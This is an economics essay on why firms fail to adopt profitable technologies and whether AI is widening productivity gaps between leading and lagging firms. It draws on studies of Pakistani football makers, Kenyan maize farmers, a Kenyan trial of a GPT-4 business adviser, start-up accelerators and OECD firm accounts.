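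The payment may have increased adoption in two ways. It compensated the workers for learning to use the die, and the demonstration let the owner see that the die worked, even if his cutters had told him it was no good. The experiment therefore supports the idea that workers' incentives held adoption back, but it cannot separate the effect of their reluctance from that of the owner's lack of information.

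A capable firm can fail to adopt a profitable technology because the people who must use it would lose by it. In a survey, the firms without the new die would have looked poorly managed or as if they had nothing to gain, but a payment that changed neither their machines nor their customers led some of them to adopt it. Management may still matter, since a sharper owner might have noticed the problem and changed the pay scheme. But that takes a different skill from running a productive workshop, and a firm could easily have one without the other.

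### Farms with high returns and no hybrid maize

Almost every firm in Sialkot would have gained from the technology, but the benefits of hybrid maize, which Suri studied in Kenya, varied much more. Hybrid maize greatly raises average farm profits, yet many farmers do not plant it. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, because Kenyan farmers had known about hybrid seed for decades and most had grown it at some point.

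The usual difference-in-differences equation contains a single effect, β, for everyone. Suri's model gives each farm its own. In simplified form, the logarithm of farm i's yield in year t is

y_it = a_t + τ_i + θ_i + (β + φ · θ_i) · h_it + ε_it

Here h_it is 1 if the farm plants hybrid maize that year and 0 if it plants ordinary maize, a_t is whatever affects all farms that season, and ε_it is everything else. τ_i covers advantages that raise yields equally with either seed, such as the farmer's hard work. θ_i, which averages zero, covers advantages with ordinary seed that can also change the gain from switching. The farm's return to hybrid maize is β + φθ_i. If φ is zero, all farms gain the same percentage. If φ is negative, farms that do worse with ordinary seed gain more from the hybrid.

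A farmer plants the hybrid if the gain from the extra harvest exceeds the extra cost of getting the seed, and both vary from farm to farm. The invented figures below, in dollars per hectare, show that the gain and the cost need not rise and fall together. They assume that the gain falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar a farm makes with ordinary seed.

| Type of farm | Harvest with ordinary seed | Gain from hybrid | Extra cost of hybrid | Net gain | Choice |
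|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a seed dealer | 60 | 40 | 55 | −15 | Never plants hybrid |
| Near a dealer | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 | Always plants hybrid |
| Near a dealer, very good soil | 130 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Switches back and forth |

Before costs, the remote farms would gain 40 from the hybrid seed, compared with 20 on the farms that always plant it, but they are right not to buy it because their extra cost is 55. A correct estimate of the gain on the farms that always plant the hybrid would therefore be too low for the remote farms. If a new road cut the extra cost there to 15, the remote farms would plant the hybrid and gain 25 after costs, more than the farms that had used it all along.

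This is roughly the pattern Suri found, with poor infrastructure as the main obstacle. The result depends on the model more than a trial's result would. Farmers who switched seed between seasons grew both kinds on the same farm, so their records give fairly direct evidence of what the hybrid added. There is no such evidence for farmers who never planted it in those years, so Suri had to estimate their returns by assuming that ordinary yields and gains were related in the same way for them as for everyone else. If remote farms also lacked fertiliser or reliable rain, the hybrid might have helped them less than the model predicts.

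Even so, the study gives good reason not to assume that non-adopters would benefit little, and so does the evidence from the Turkish firms that took up AI once faster cables arrived.

### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

Kenyan farmers knew roughly what hybrid maize would yield, but a business owner who asks an AI system for advice may get an answer that is good, useless or damaging. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested such advice on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs between May and November 2023. They randomly chose 322 to receive a WhatsApp assistant based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 entrepreneurs received a standard business guide, so that both groups had some help and some reason to think about their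 business.

The entrepreneurs had answered advertisements on Facebook and completed three surveys before the lottery. The median participant was 26 years old, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. The businesses ranged from fast-food outlets to poultry farms, and most were tiny. The middle 90 per cent made monthly profits of between about 15 and 340 dollars. Over the next two months, 97 per cent of the entrepreneurs completed all four follow-up surveys.

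Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations. It reflects a business's size as well as its profitability, but does not measure productivity. They also split the sample at the index's pre-trial median, as they had announced in advance.

| Owners | Effect of access to the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
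|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median beforehand | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the two halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The average effect was close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the weaker half's performance by nearly 10 per cent and may have raised the stronger half's by over 15 per cent. The loss is better established than the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for multiple testing, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the halves.

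Average monthly profit rose from 19,010 to 25,987 Kenyan shillings (37 per cent) among owners with the assistant, and from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings (28 per cent) in the control group, which had the business guide. The difference between these rises is well within what chance could produce. Without the control group, the whole 37 per cent rise could have been mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The lottery also keeps temporary bad luck from distorting the comparison, since recovery from a poor few months was equally likely in both groups.

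If strong businesses adopt this kind of AI first, even a perfect estimate of their gain, about 15 per cent, would be wrong for the remaining businesses, which would lose nearly 10 per cent. For Suri's farms, an estimate based on adopters would be too low, because the farms without hybrid maize had more to gain than those with it. Knowing that adopters were already ahead is therefore not enough to predict whether the others would gain more or less than adopters did.

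The trial does not show which owners would have adopted AI by themselves, but earlier use of ChatGPT gives a hint. According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, 36 per cent of participants were already using it at least once a week, which makes them early adopters by mid-2023 standards. The assistant's effect on them did not clearly differ from its effect on the others. However, they may have had less to gain from a second chatbot, and some in the control group presumably kept using ChatGPT. The team's later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, conflicts with the appendix, stating that 80 per cent of participants had never used any generative AI.

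The reason the weaker owners did worse is less certain than the result itself. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues thought that these owners had asked for help with harder problems. They later dropped this explanation after finding that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. In the *MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East* article, they point instead to how owners used the advice. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and buy advertising, which cost them money without bringing in enough customers. Among the stronger owners, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

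This explanation is plausible, but the lottery does not directly support it, because owners chose which advice to follow. Weaker owners may have cut prices because they were already desperate for customers. The survey questions on possible explanations did not settle the question either. Of seven indices, on topics such as management practices and innovation, only time management showed a significant effect, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

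No replication appears to have been published yet. The trial used a 2023 model that had only the information owners typed into it, and a newer one with access to a shop's accounts might give fewer generic answers. Two registered trials could add evidence. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests a short online course that combines generative AI with basic business practices. *AI Adoption* follows 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms for a year after a half-day workshop. Some firms get only the workshop, some also get a year's free use of a paid AI tool, and some get the tool and nine months of consulting. If firms gain little from the tool alone but a lot when consulting is added, the obstacle is co-invention rather than the subscription fee.

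### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, have already tested something close to this with 515 start-ups in an online accelerator, a training programme for new companies. They argue that firms struggle to discover where AI creates value in their work, and call this the mapping problem. Solving it is an early step in co-invention.

Every start-up in the trial received about 25,000 dollars' worth of AI credits and software, along with weekly technical training. The lottery decided only what founders learned in an hour-long weekly workshop. One group studied general business methods, such as how to test an idea on customers. The other studied companies that had reorganised themselves around AI. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes one of these companies, FazeShift, which automated all eight steps of a process for collecting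 payments. Clerks had previously copied data between programs, and people now handle the exceptions.

By the end of the programme, start-ups in the AI workshops had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 in the other group. The extra uses were mainly in product development and strategy. The start-ups in the workshops also completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 11 percentage points more likely to have won paying customers (about 72 per cent, compared with 61). Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group. They planned to raise 39.5 per cent less outside capital, but their demand for labour did not change.

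Every firm in the trial used AI, so it compares adopters that had seen many possible uses with adopters that had seen fewer. It therefore cannot support Clark's (2026) conclusion, in *Import AI 452*, that AI firms will out-compete firms without AI. The trial is still relevant to the adopter gap, because if an hour a week of examples can nearly double revenue, firms with the same software could differ greatly in performance, and a survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would not show why.

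The revenue figure should be treated with some caution. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered the trial in advance with the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months as its main outcomes, and revenue as a secondary one. Revenue also varies enormously among start-ups, so a handful of successes can change the average substantially. Only about a third had any revenue at the outset, according to Buteau's *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*. One that began with none reached 40,000 dollars during the ten-week programme, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

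*Mapping AI into Production* reports that the gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The researchers compared the top of one group with the top of the other after the trial. The start-ups at the top may not have been ahead at the beginning, so the result does not show that the best start-ups gained most. The invented figures below show the revenue of five start-ups, in thousands of dollars, with and without the workshops.

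| Start-up | Without the workshops | With the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 10 | 10 |

Only B gains, and it would otherwise have ranked second from last. In a real trial, researchers cannot see the same start-up in both columns. They see one group with revenues of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 and another with 0, 2, 3, 10 and 20. The differences at each rank are 0, 1, 1, 7 and 10, so gains appear larger at higher ranks, although E gained nothing.

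To find out whether the stronger start-ups gained more, researchers have to divide them by their position beforehand, as in the Kenyan trial. Nielsen reports that the gains were not strongly concentrated among those already ahead. The effect on winning customers was 19.6 percentage points higher among start-ups that had none at the outset, according to a passage from the paper that thinkingaides quotes in *The Mapping Problem*. Part of that difference arises because a company that already has customers cannot win its first.

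The results of the two AI trials therefore differ on whether stronger firms gain more, possibly for several reasons. The start-ups saw worked examples of what to do, whereas the Kenyan owners had to pick good suggestions out of a mixed list. All the start-ups had also been admitted to a selective programme, so the weakest of them may have had better judgement than many of the Kenyan owners. The trials also used different definitions of "ahead", and a start-up met its definition if it had launched a product, earned revenue or raised money, which depends as much on its age as on its founders' ability.

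Clark also quotes an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26 per cent. This restates the main result, since the workshops led to 2.7 more uses and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9. The calculation treats the lottery as an instrument for the number of AI uses, so it assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing that number. The estimated effect of the workshops as a whole doesn't depend on this assumption. But the workshops may have raised revenue in other ways. One of the case studies was Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its work as a manual service from the first day, automated it later and put off raising money until the end. A founder who copied this would win paying customers sooner and ask investors for less, even without finding any new use for AI.

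It is uncertain how far the results extend to other companies. The median start-up had four people, who could rearrange their work quickly. An established manufacturer has old systems to replace, and its staff may have as little reason to cooperate as the cutters in Sialkot.

### Why gains among workers do not predict gains among firms

In the best-known study of AI at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the average gain as 14 to 15 per cent more problems solved per hour. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 per cent and the most skilled gained almost nothing. This pattern among workers in one company need not hold among firms, so it does not necessarily contradict the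 Kenyan result. The company had chosen the task, bought a suitable tool and decided how to use it. A new agent had only to accept or reject a suggested reply, while a Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide what the problem was and whether the answer suited the shop.

The assistant also drew on the company's past conversations with customers, so in effect it passed on to beginners what the best agents already did. A company with few good agents, or no usable records, has less to pass on. In the invented example below, AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts within each of two firms but widens the gap between the firms. The figures are problems solved per day, and each firm has equal numbers of beginners and experts.

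| | Beginners, before → after | Experts, before → after | Firm average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with good records | 10 → 14 | 14 → 15 | 12 → 14.5 |
| Firm with poor records | 6 → 7 | 8 → 8 | 7 → 7.5 |

Beginners gain more than experts in both firms, but the gap between the firms grows from 5 to 7. A study of only one firm would find that AI makes its workers more equal, but would provide no information about the other firm.

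A gain at one task can also add little to a firm's total output. If customer support takes up a tenth of a company's working hours, making agents 15 per cent faster saves only about 1.3 per cent of the company's total hours. Faster work is also not always better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba sped up customer service, raised customers' ratings and narrowed the gap in ratings between agents. But customers came back with unsolved problems about as often as before, and some of the best agents gave worse service.

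Even within a single firm, the gain depends heavily on where managers use the technology. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomised experiments on seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer. According to Imas's summary, a customer-service chatbot raised sales by 16 per cent, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by only 2 per cent. Because the experiments randomised customers and products, these figures apply to a retailer that had already adopted AI and had the staff to build it into its website, and a shop without such staff could buy the same model and get neither gain.

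## Industry data on the gap between leading and lagging firms

If the strongest firms adopt a new technology first and it raises their productivity, they should pull further ahead of others in their industry. Economists can look for this widening gap in company accounts, which cover far more firms than any trial. The most productive firms in rich countries did pull further ahead during the 2000s, and digital technology may explain part of this. But the accounts rarely record which technologies a firm uses, and several other causes can widen the gap just as much.

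Suppose the leading firms in an industry produce 120 per worker and the others 100, a lead of 20 per cent. The invented figures below show four ways that lead could grow to about 26 per cent.

| What happened | Leaders | Other firms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders were already growing faster, and the technology did nothing | 126 | 100 | 26% |
| The technology adds 5% at any firm, but only leaders have adopted it | 126 | 100 | 26% |
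| All firms adopted it, and leaders gained 10% while others gained 5% | 132 | 105 | 26% |
| Leaders raised their prices by 5%, and the technology did nothing | 126 | 100 | 26% |

If the leading firms only adopted the technology earlier, their lead will return to 20 per cent once the others adopt it. If they gain more from the technology, the wider lead will last. If they were already growing faster, or raised their prices, the technology did not widen the lead.

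A large gap at one date is even less informative. De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre (2025) report in *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms* that across nine countries, the firm at the 90th percentile produces about five times as much per worker as the firm at the 10th percentile in the same industry. Researchers therefore look at how the gap changes over time.

### How far the leaders pulled ahead

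Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), in *The Best versus the Rest*, studied the accounts of firms in 24 OECD countries, excluding firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer. They call a firm a leader in a given year if it is among roughly the most productive 5 per cent of firms in its industry across all the countries. Because the database grew over time, mostly by adding smaller firms, they fixed the number of leaders in each industry at 5 per cent of its firms in a typical year. For total factor productivity (TFP), this gives about 80 leaders in a typical industry.

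The table shows how fast average labour productivity grew in each group between 2001 and 2013. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows how much the ratio between the two groups' productivity rose over the whole period.

| | Leaders, yearly growth | Other firms, yearly growth | Rise in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services outside finance | 3.6% | 0.4% | 47% |

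To check whether small firms joining the database had pulled down the average of the lagging firms, Andrews and colleagues compared their figures with national statistics for each industry, which showed similar trends. The gap also widened when they defined industries more narrowly or left out multinationals, which can shift profits between countries.

About three-quarters of the increase in the gap had happened by 2007. Until then, leaders' labour productivity grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year and other firms' by about 1 per cent. After 2008, leaders' productivity growth slowed to about 1 per cent a year and other firms' productivity stopped growing. Few firms used cloud computing or machine learning before 2007, so if technology caused most of the increase, it must have been an older technology, such as the internet or business software. Trade also expanded quickly in those years, and the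 paper lists globalisation as another possible cause.

In 2013 the leaders in labour productivity employed slightly fewer workers on average than other firms in manufacturing (45 compared with 49) and far fewer in services (38 compared with 60). But they had more than three times the sales and, in manufacturing, about three times the capital per worker. Manufacturers that led in TFP employed more people than others (74 compared with 48). So a technology that large employers adopt first may not reach the most productive firms first.

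### Prices, unrecorded investment and changing leaders

The accounts contain no prices for individual firms, so leaders may look increasingly productive because they charge more. To check this, Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's mark-up, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit:

mark-up = β / s

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 per cent, estimated for the whole industry, and s is wages as a share of the firm's value added. If β is 0.7, a firm that pays out 70 per cent of its value added in wages has a mark-up of 1, meaning no market power. One that pays out 50 per cent has a mark-up of 1.4. The researchers then subtracted the logarithm of the mark-up from the logarithm of TFP.

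Correcting for mark-ups made little difference to the widening gap in manufacturing. In services, leaders' mark-ups rose faster than other firms' before the 2008 financial crisis, and this accounted for about a third of the widening of the gap in total factor productivity (TFP) up to then.

The correction could also remove some real gains from technology. If a firm automates and its wage share falls from 70 to 60 per cent, the formula raises its estimated mark-up from 1 to 1.17 even if its prices stay the same. Leaders that automated more than others would appear to have gained market power, and the corrected gap would be too small. The formula also assumes that firms can adjust their workforce freely, but the gap also widened when the researchers used materials instead of labour for 18 of the countries.

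Ordinary capital explains part of the gap in services but not the gap in manufacturing, where capital per worker grew slightly faster at other firms than at leaders. But balance sheets mostly leave out intangible investment such as staff training, so some of the leaders' apparent gain in TFP could be the return on it. Andrews and colleagues accept this and describe the gap as technological only in a broad sense that includes management and know-how. This makes it hard to separate a technology's effect from that of the co-invention that accompanies it.

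The leaders also change from year to year, so their growth rate does not describe a fixed set of firms. Suppose the leading firm's productivity falls from 200 to 160 in a year, while another firm's rises from 150 to 210. The leader's productivity has then grown by 5 per cent, although the original leader's has fallen by 20 per cent. In services between 2001 and 2003, only a third of the leaders had been leaders two years earlier. By 2011–2013 the share was 43 per cent.

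With so much turnover, larger swings in luck from year to year could widen the gap without any lasting change. But the gap still widened when the researchers averaged each firm's productivity over three years. Turnover is a bigger problem for learning about adoption. A firm may be among the leaders because it adopted a technology two years ago, or it may have led first and adopted later. The researchers cannot tell these cases apart because they have no data on the technologies each firm used.

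### Did technology spread more slowly?

Andrews and colleagues suggest that technology stopped spreading as easily from leaders to other firms. In many models of growth, a firm far behind should improve faster because it has more to copy. They estimated that the average firm closed about 15 per cent of its TFP gap with the leaders each year in the late 1990s, but only 11 per cent in 2010–2014. At those rates, the time needed to close half the gap rises from

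log(0.5) / log(1 − 0.15) = 4.3 years

to about 6 years. Some of this catching up is just recovery from a bad year, though, so the fall could partly mean that bad years came to last longer.

Diffusion may have slowed because new technology needs more know-how and co-invention than older technology did, and early adopters have these while other firms lack them. It may also have slowed because weak competition let firms survive without improving. The share of firms aged five years or less fell, while old firms with repeated losses became more likely to stay in business. In French cotton spinning, by contrast, the gap narrowed because weak mills closed. The survival of weak firms can therefore widen a gap even if the leaders gain nothing from new technology.

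The gap grew most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. Andrews and colleagues calculate that if governments had reformed retail and professional services as much as they reformed telecommunications, the growth of the TFP gap might have been up to 50 per cent smaller. The estimate may overstate the effect of reform, because governments may have found it easier to reform industries that were already changing quickly.

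In years when an industry's TFP gap was unusually wide, its overall TFP tended to be unusually low. A gap wider by 0.3 log points, about the increase between 2001 and 2007, went with overall TFP that was 3.5 per cent lower. If leaders had become more productive while other firms stayed the same, overall TFP should have been higher. This supports the view that something held the other firms back, but it does not show that the obstacle was slow adoption.

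The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* repeats the calculation with newer data for 2003 to 2020 and again finds that the labour productivity gap between leading firms and the rest widened, especially in services.

### Digital adoption in European industries

Gal, Nicoletti and colleagues (2019), in *Digitalisation and Productivity*, came closer to testing the role of technology. They combined the accounts of firms in 19 European Union countries and Turkey with surveys of how many firms in each industry used certain digital technologies between 2010 and 2015. The technologies included high-speed broadband, cloud computing, enterprise resource planning software (which links functions such as purchasing, stock control and accounts) and customer relationship software (which tracks sales and clients).

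In simplified form, they estimated

growth of firm's TFP = a · growth of leaders' TFP + b · gap + c · adoption + other factors

Here the gap is the firm's distance from the leaders a year earlier, and adoption is the share of firms in its industry and country that use the technology. The coefficient c measures how much faster firms' TFP grows in industries where the technology is common. The researchers excluded the leaders (the top 5 per cent) and divided the remaining firms into quarters by initial productivity. The table gives the difference in yearly TFP growth, in percentage points, associated with 10 percentage points more adoption in the industry.

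| Technology | Least productive quarter | Most productive quarter |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed broadband | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Customer relationship software | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Enterprise resource planning | 0.0, not significant | 1.1 |
| Cloud computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |

For three of the four technologies, firms that were already productive gained more. Measuring adoption by industry reduces the problem of reverse causality, because a single firm's success has little influence on its industry's adoption rate. For enterprise resource planning, the result by productivity quartile also held when Gal and colleagues used adoption rates from earlier years.

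The design cannot show whether productive firms gained more from adopting or adopted more often. Suppose every adopter gains 5 per cent. If adoption rises by 20 percentage points among the most productive firms and by 5 points among the least productive, the average gain is 1 per cent in the first group and 0.25 per cent in the second. The most productive firms appear to benefit four times as much, although each adopter gained the same. Gal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they also cannot rule out that productive firms benefited more from dealing with other digital businesses.

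The estimates also look too large to come from adoption alone. If broadband use in the top quarter rose by 10 percentage points and only the new users gained, each would have had to raise its TFP growth by 19 points a year. Spillovers between firms could account for some of this, but industries with good broadband probably had other advantages too.

Gal and colleagues calculate that the five technologies they studied could explain about half of the divergence between the top and bottom quarters, or 0.28 to 0.35 of the 0.64 percentage points a year. They assume that the link is causal and that no firm used cloud computing in 2010, which exaggerates how quickly it spread. The estimate also depends on one coefficient, whose 95 per cent confidence interval implies a share anywhere from under a tenth to nearly all of the divergence.

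Cloud computing is the only technology in the table from which the least productive firms gained slightly more. It also helped the smallest firms most, probably because they could rent computers instead of buying them. Enterprise resource planning helped the largest firms most. But when Gal and colleagues divided firms by both size and productivity, the most productive ones gained most from every technology, so the least productive firms may have gained more from cloud computing because they tended to be small. Research using industry-wide advances in digital technology as an instrument has also found strong productivity gains from software investment at low-productivity firms.

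A shortage of skills may explain why weaker firms often gained less. The estimated gain from broadband was more than a quarter smaller in industries with many shortages than in those with few, and shortages hurt the less productive firms most. These firms may find it harder to attract staff who could make the technology useful. If so, their small gains during a shortage would understate what they could gain with the right staff.

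### Computing and the growth of large firms

Large firms may gain more from technology than smaller ones even if they are no more productive to begin with. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, model a firm that uses computers to copy the routines of its best site to its other sites. Suppose a company has ten warehouses of equal size. One handles 120 orders per worker and the other nine handle 100, so the average is 102. If software lets every warehouse match the best one, the average rises to 120, a gain of 18 per cent. A rival with a single warehouse that handles 102 orders per worker has no better site to copy, so it gains nothing, although it started out equally productive.

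In census data on about 5,000 American firms, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that more investment in information technology was associated with higher sales and with a few firms making a larger share of their industry's sales. Larger firms benefited more. The results held when the researchers used instrumental variables and when they compared changes over long periods, which suggests that the investment caused at least some of the growth.

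In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported that computing increased concentration in both sales and employment, but in the revised version the effect on employment is ambiguous. Either way, sales grew more than employment, so large firms that invest heavily in computers can move ahead in labour productivity as well as size, though not necessarily in TFP.

Bessen (2017), in *Information Technology & Industry Concentration*, examined computer systems that firms build or adapt for their own use. In American industries that used more of these systems, the four largest firms had bigger plants, higher labour productivity and higher profit margins relative to the rest. Bessen also used instrumental variables and concluded that the systems played a major part in rising concentration. The higher margins may partly reflect higher prices, so concentration is not a reliable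 measure of how much a technology improves production.

According to ProMarket, the four largest firms in the average American retail industry had 30 per cent of the market in the 1990s and over 40 per cent in the 2010s. The OECD reports a smaller rise in Europe, where the share of the eight largest firms in the average service industry grew by 4 percentage points between 2000 and 2014. Leading firms gained more market share in industries that relied heavily on software, research and other intangible assets.

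This research supports the prediction that fixed costs favour large firms and adds a reason why large firms may also gain more per worker. It applies better to technology that a company can develop once and use at many sites than to a chatbot that any rival can rent.

### AI and the productivity gap

*The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing a large and growing gap in AI use among the company's business customers. In January 2026, the top 10 per cent of firms by usage generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the median firm. By June, the ratio was 8.3. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model produces, and an AI agent working through a long task can use far more of them than a person asking questions. The ratios measure how intensively firms use AI, not how much they gain from it. The top 10 per cent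 in June may also include many firms that were not in that group in January.

Firms that adopt AI already differ from other firms in ways that could widen the productivity gap even without AI. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, found that German firms with continuous research programmes were about 35 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in 2025 than similar firms that did not innovate. Their review of earlier studies also found that larger firms tend to show bigger productivity gains from AI. Those studies were not experiments, so some of the difference could come from advantages larger firms already had.

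Other recent evidence compares whole industries. *Mind the Gap*, which covers Europe and the United States, finds faster productivity growth in industries where more firms and workers use AI, but does not establish that AI caused it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, but many smaller ones were only starting, so gains could reach large firms first. Industry averages do not show whether the most productive firms gained more than the others, because an average can rise when leaders pull ahead, when weaker firms catch up or when all firms improve together.

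*Rewiring Europe* (2026) describes productivity growth among the world's leading firms as fairly strong and possibly accelerating. This could be an early benefit of AI, but leading firms were also pulling away from other firms twenty years ago, without AI. The OECD describes AI's effects on productivity as "not yet fully evident".

These data do not yet show that AI has widened the productivity gap between firms. The main studies of leaders and laggards end in 2013 and 2015, and the OECD's updated figures end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. To look for an effect, researchers could rank firms by 2021 productivity and follow them afterwards, comparing industries where AI use rose quickly with those where it rose slowly. They would also need to know which firms used AI, to tell whether any widening came from leaders adopting it sooner or gaining more from it.
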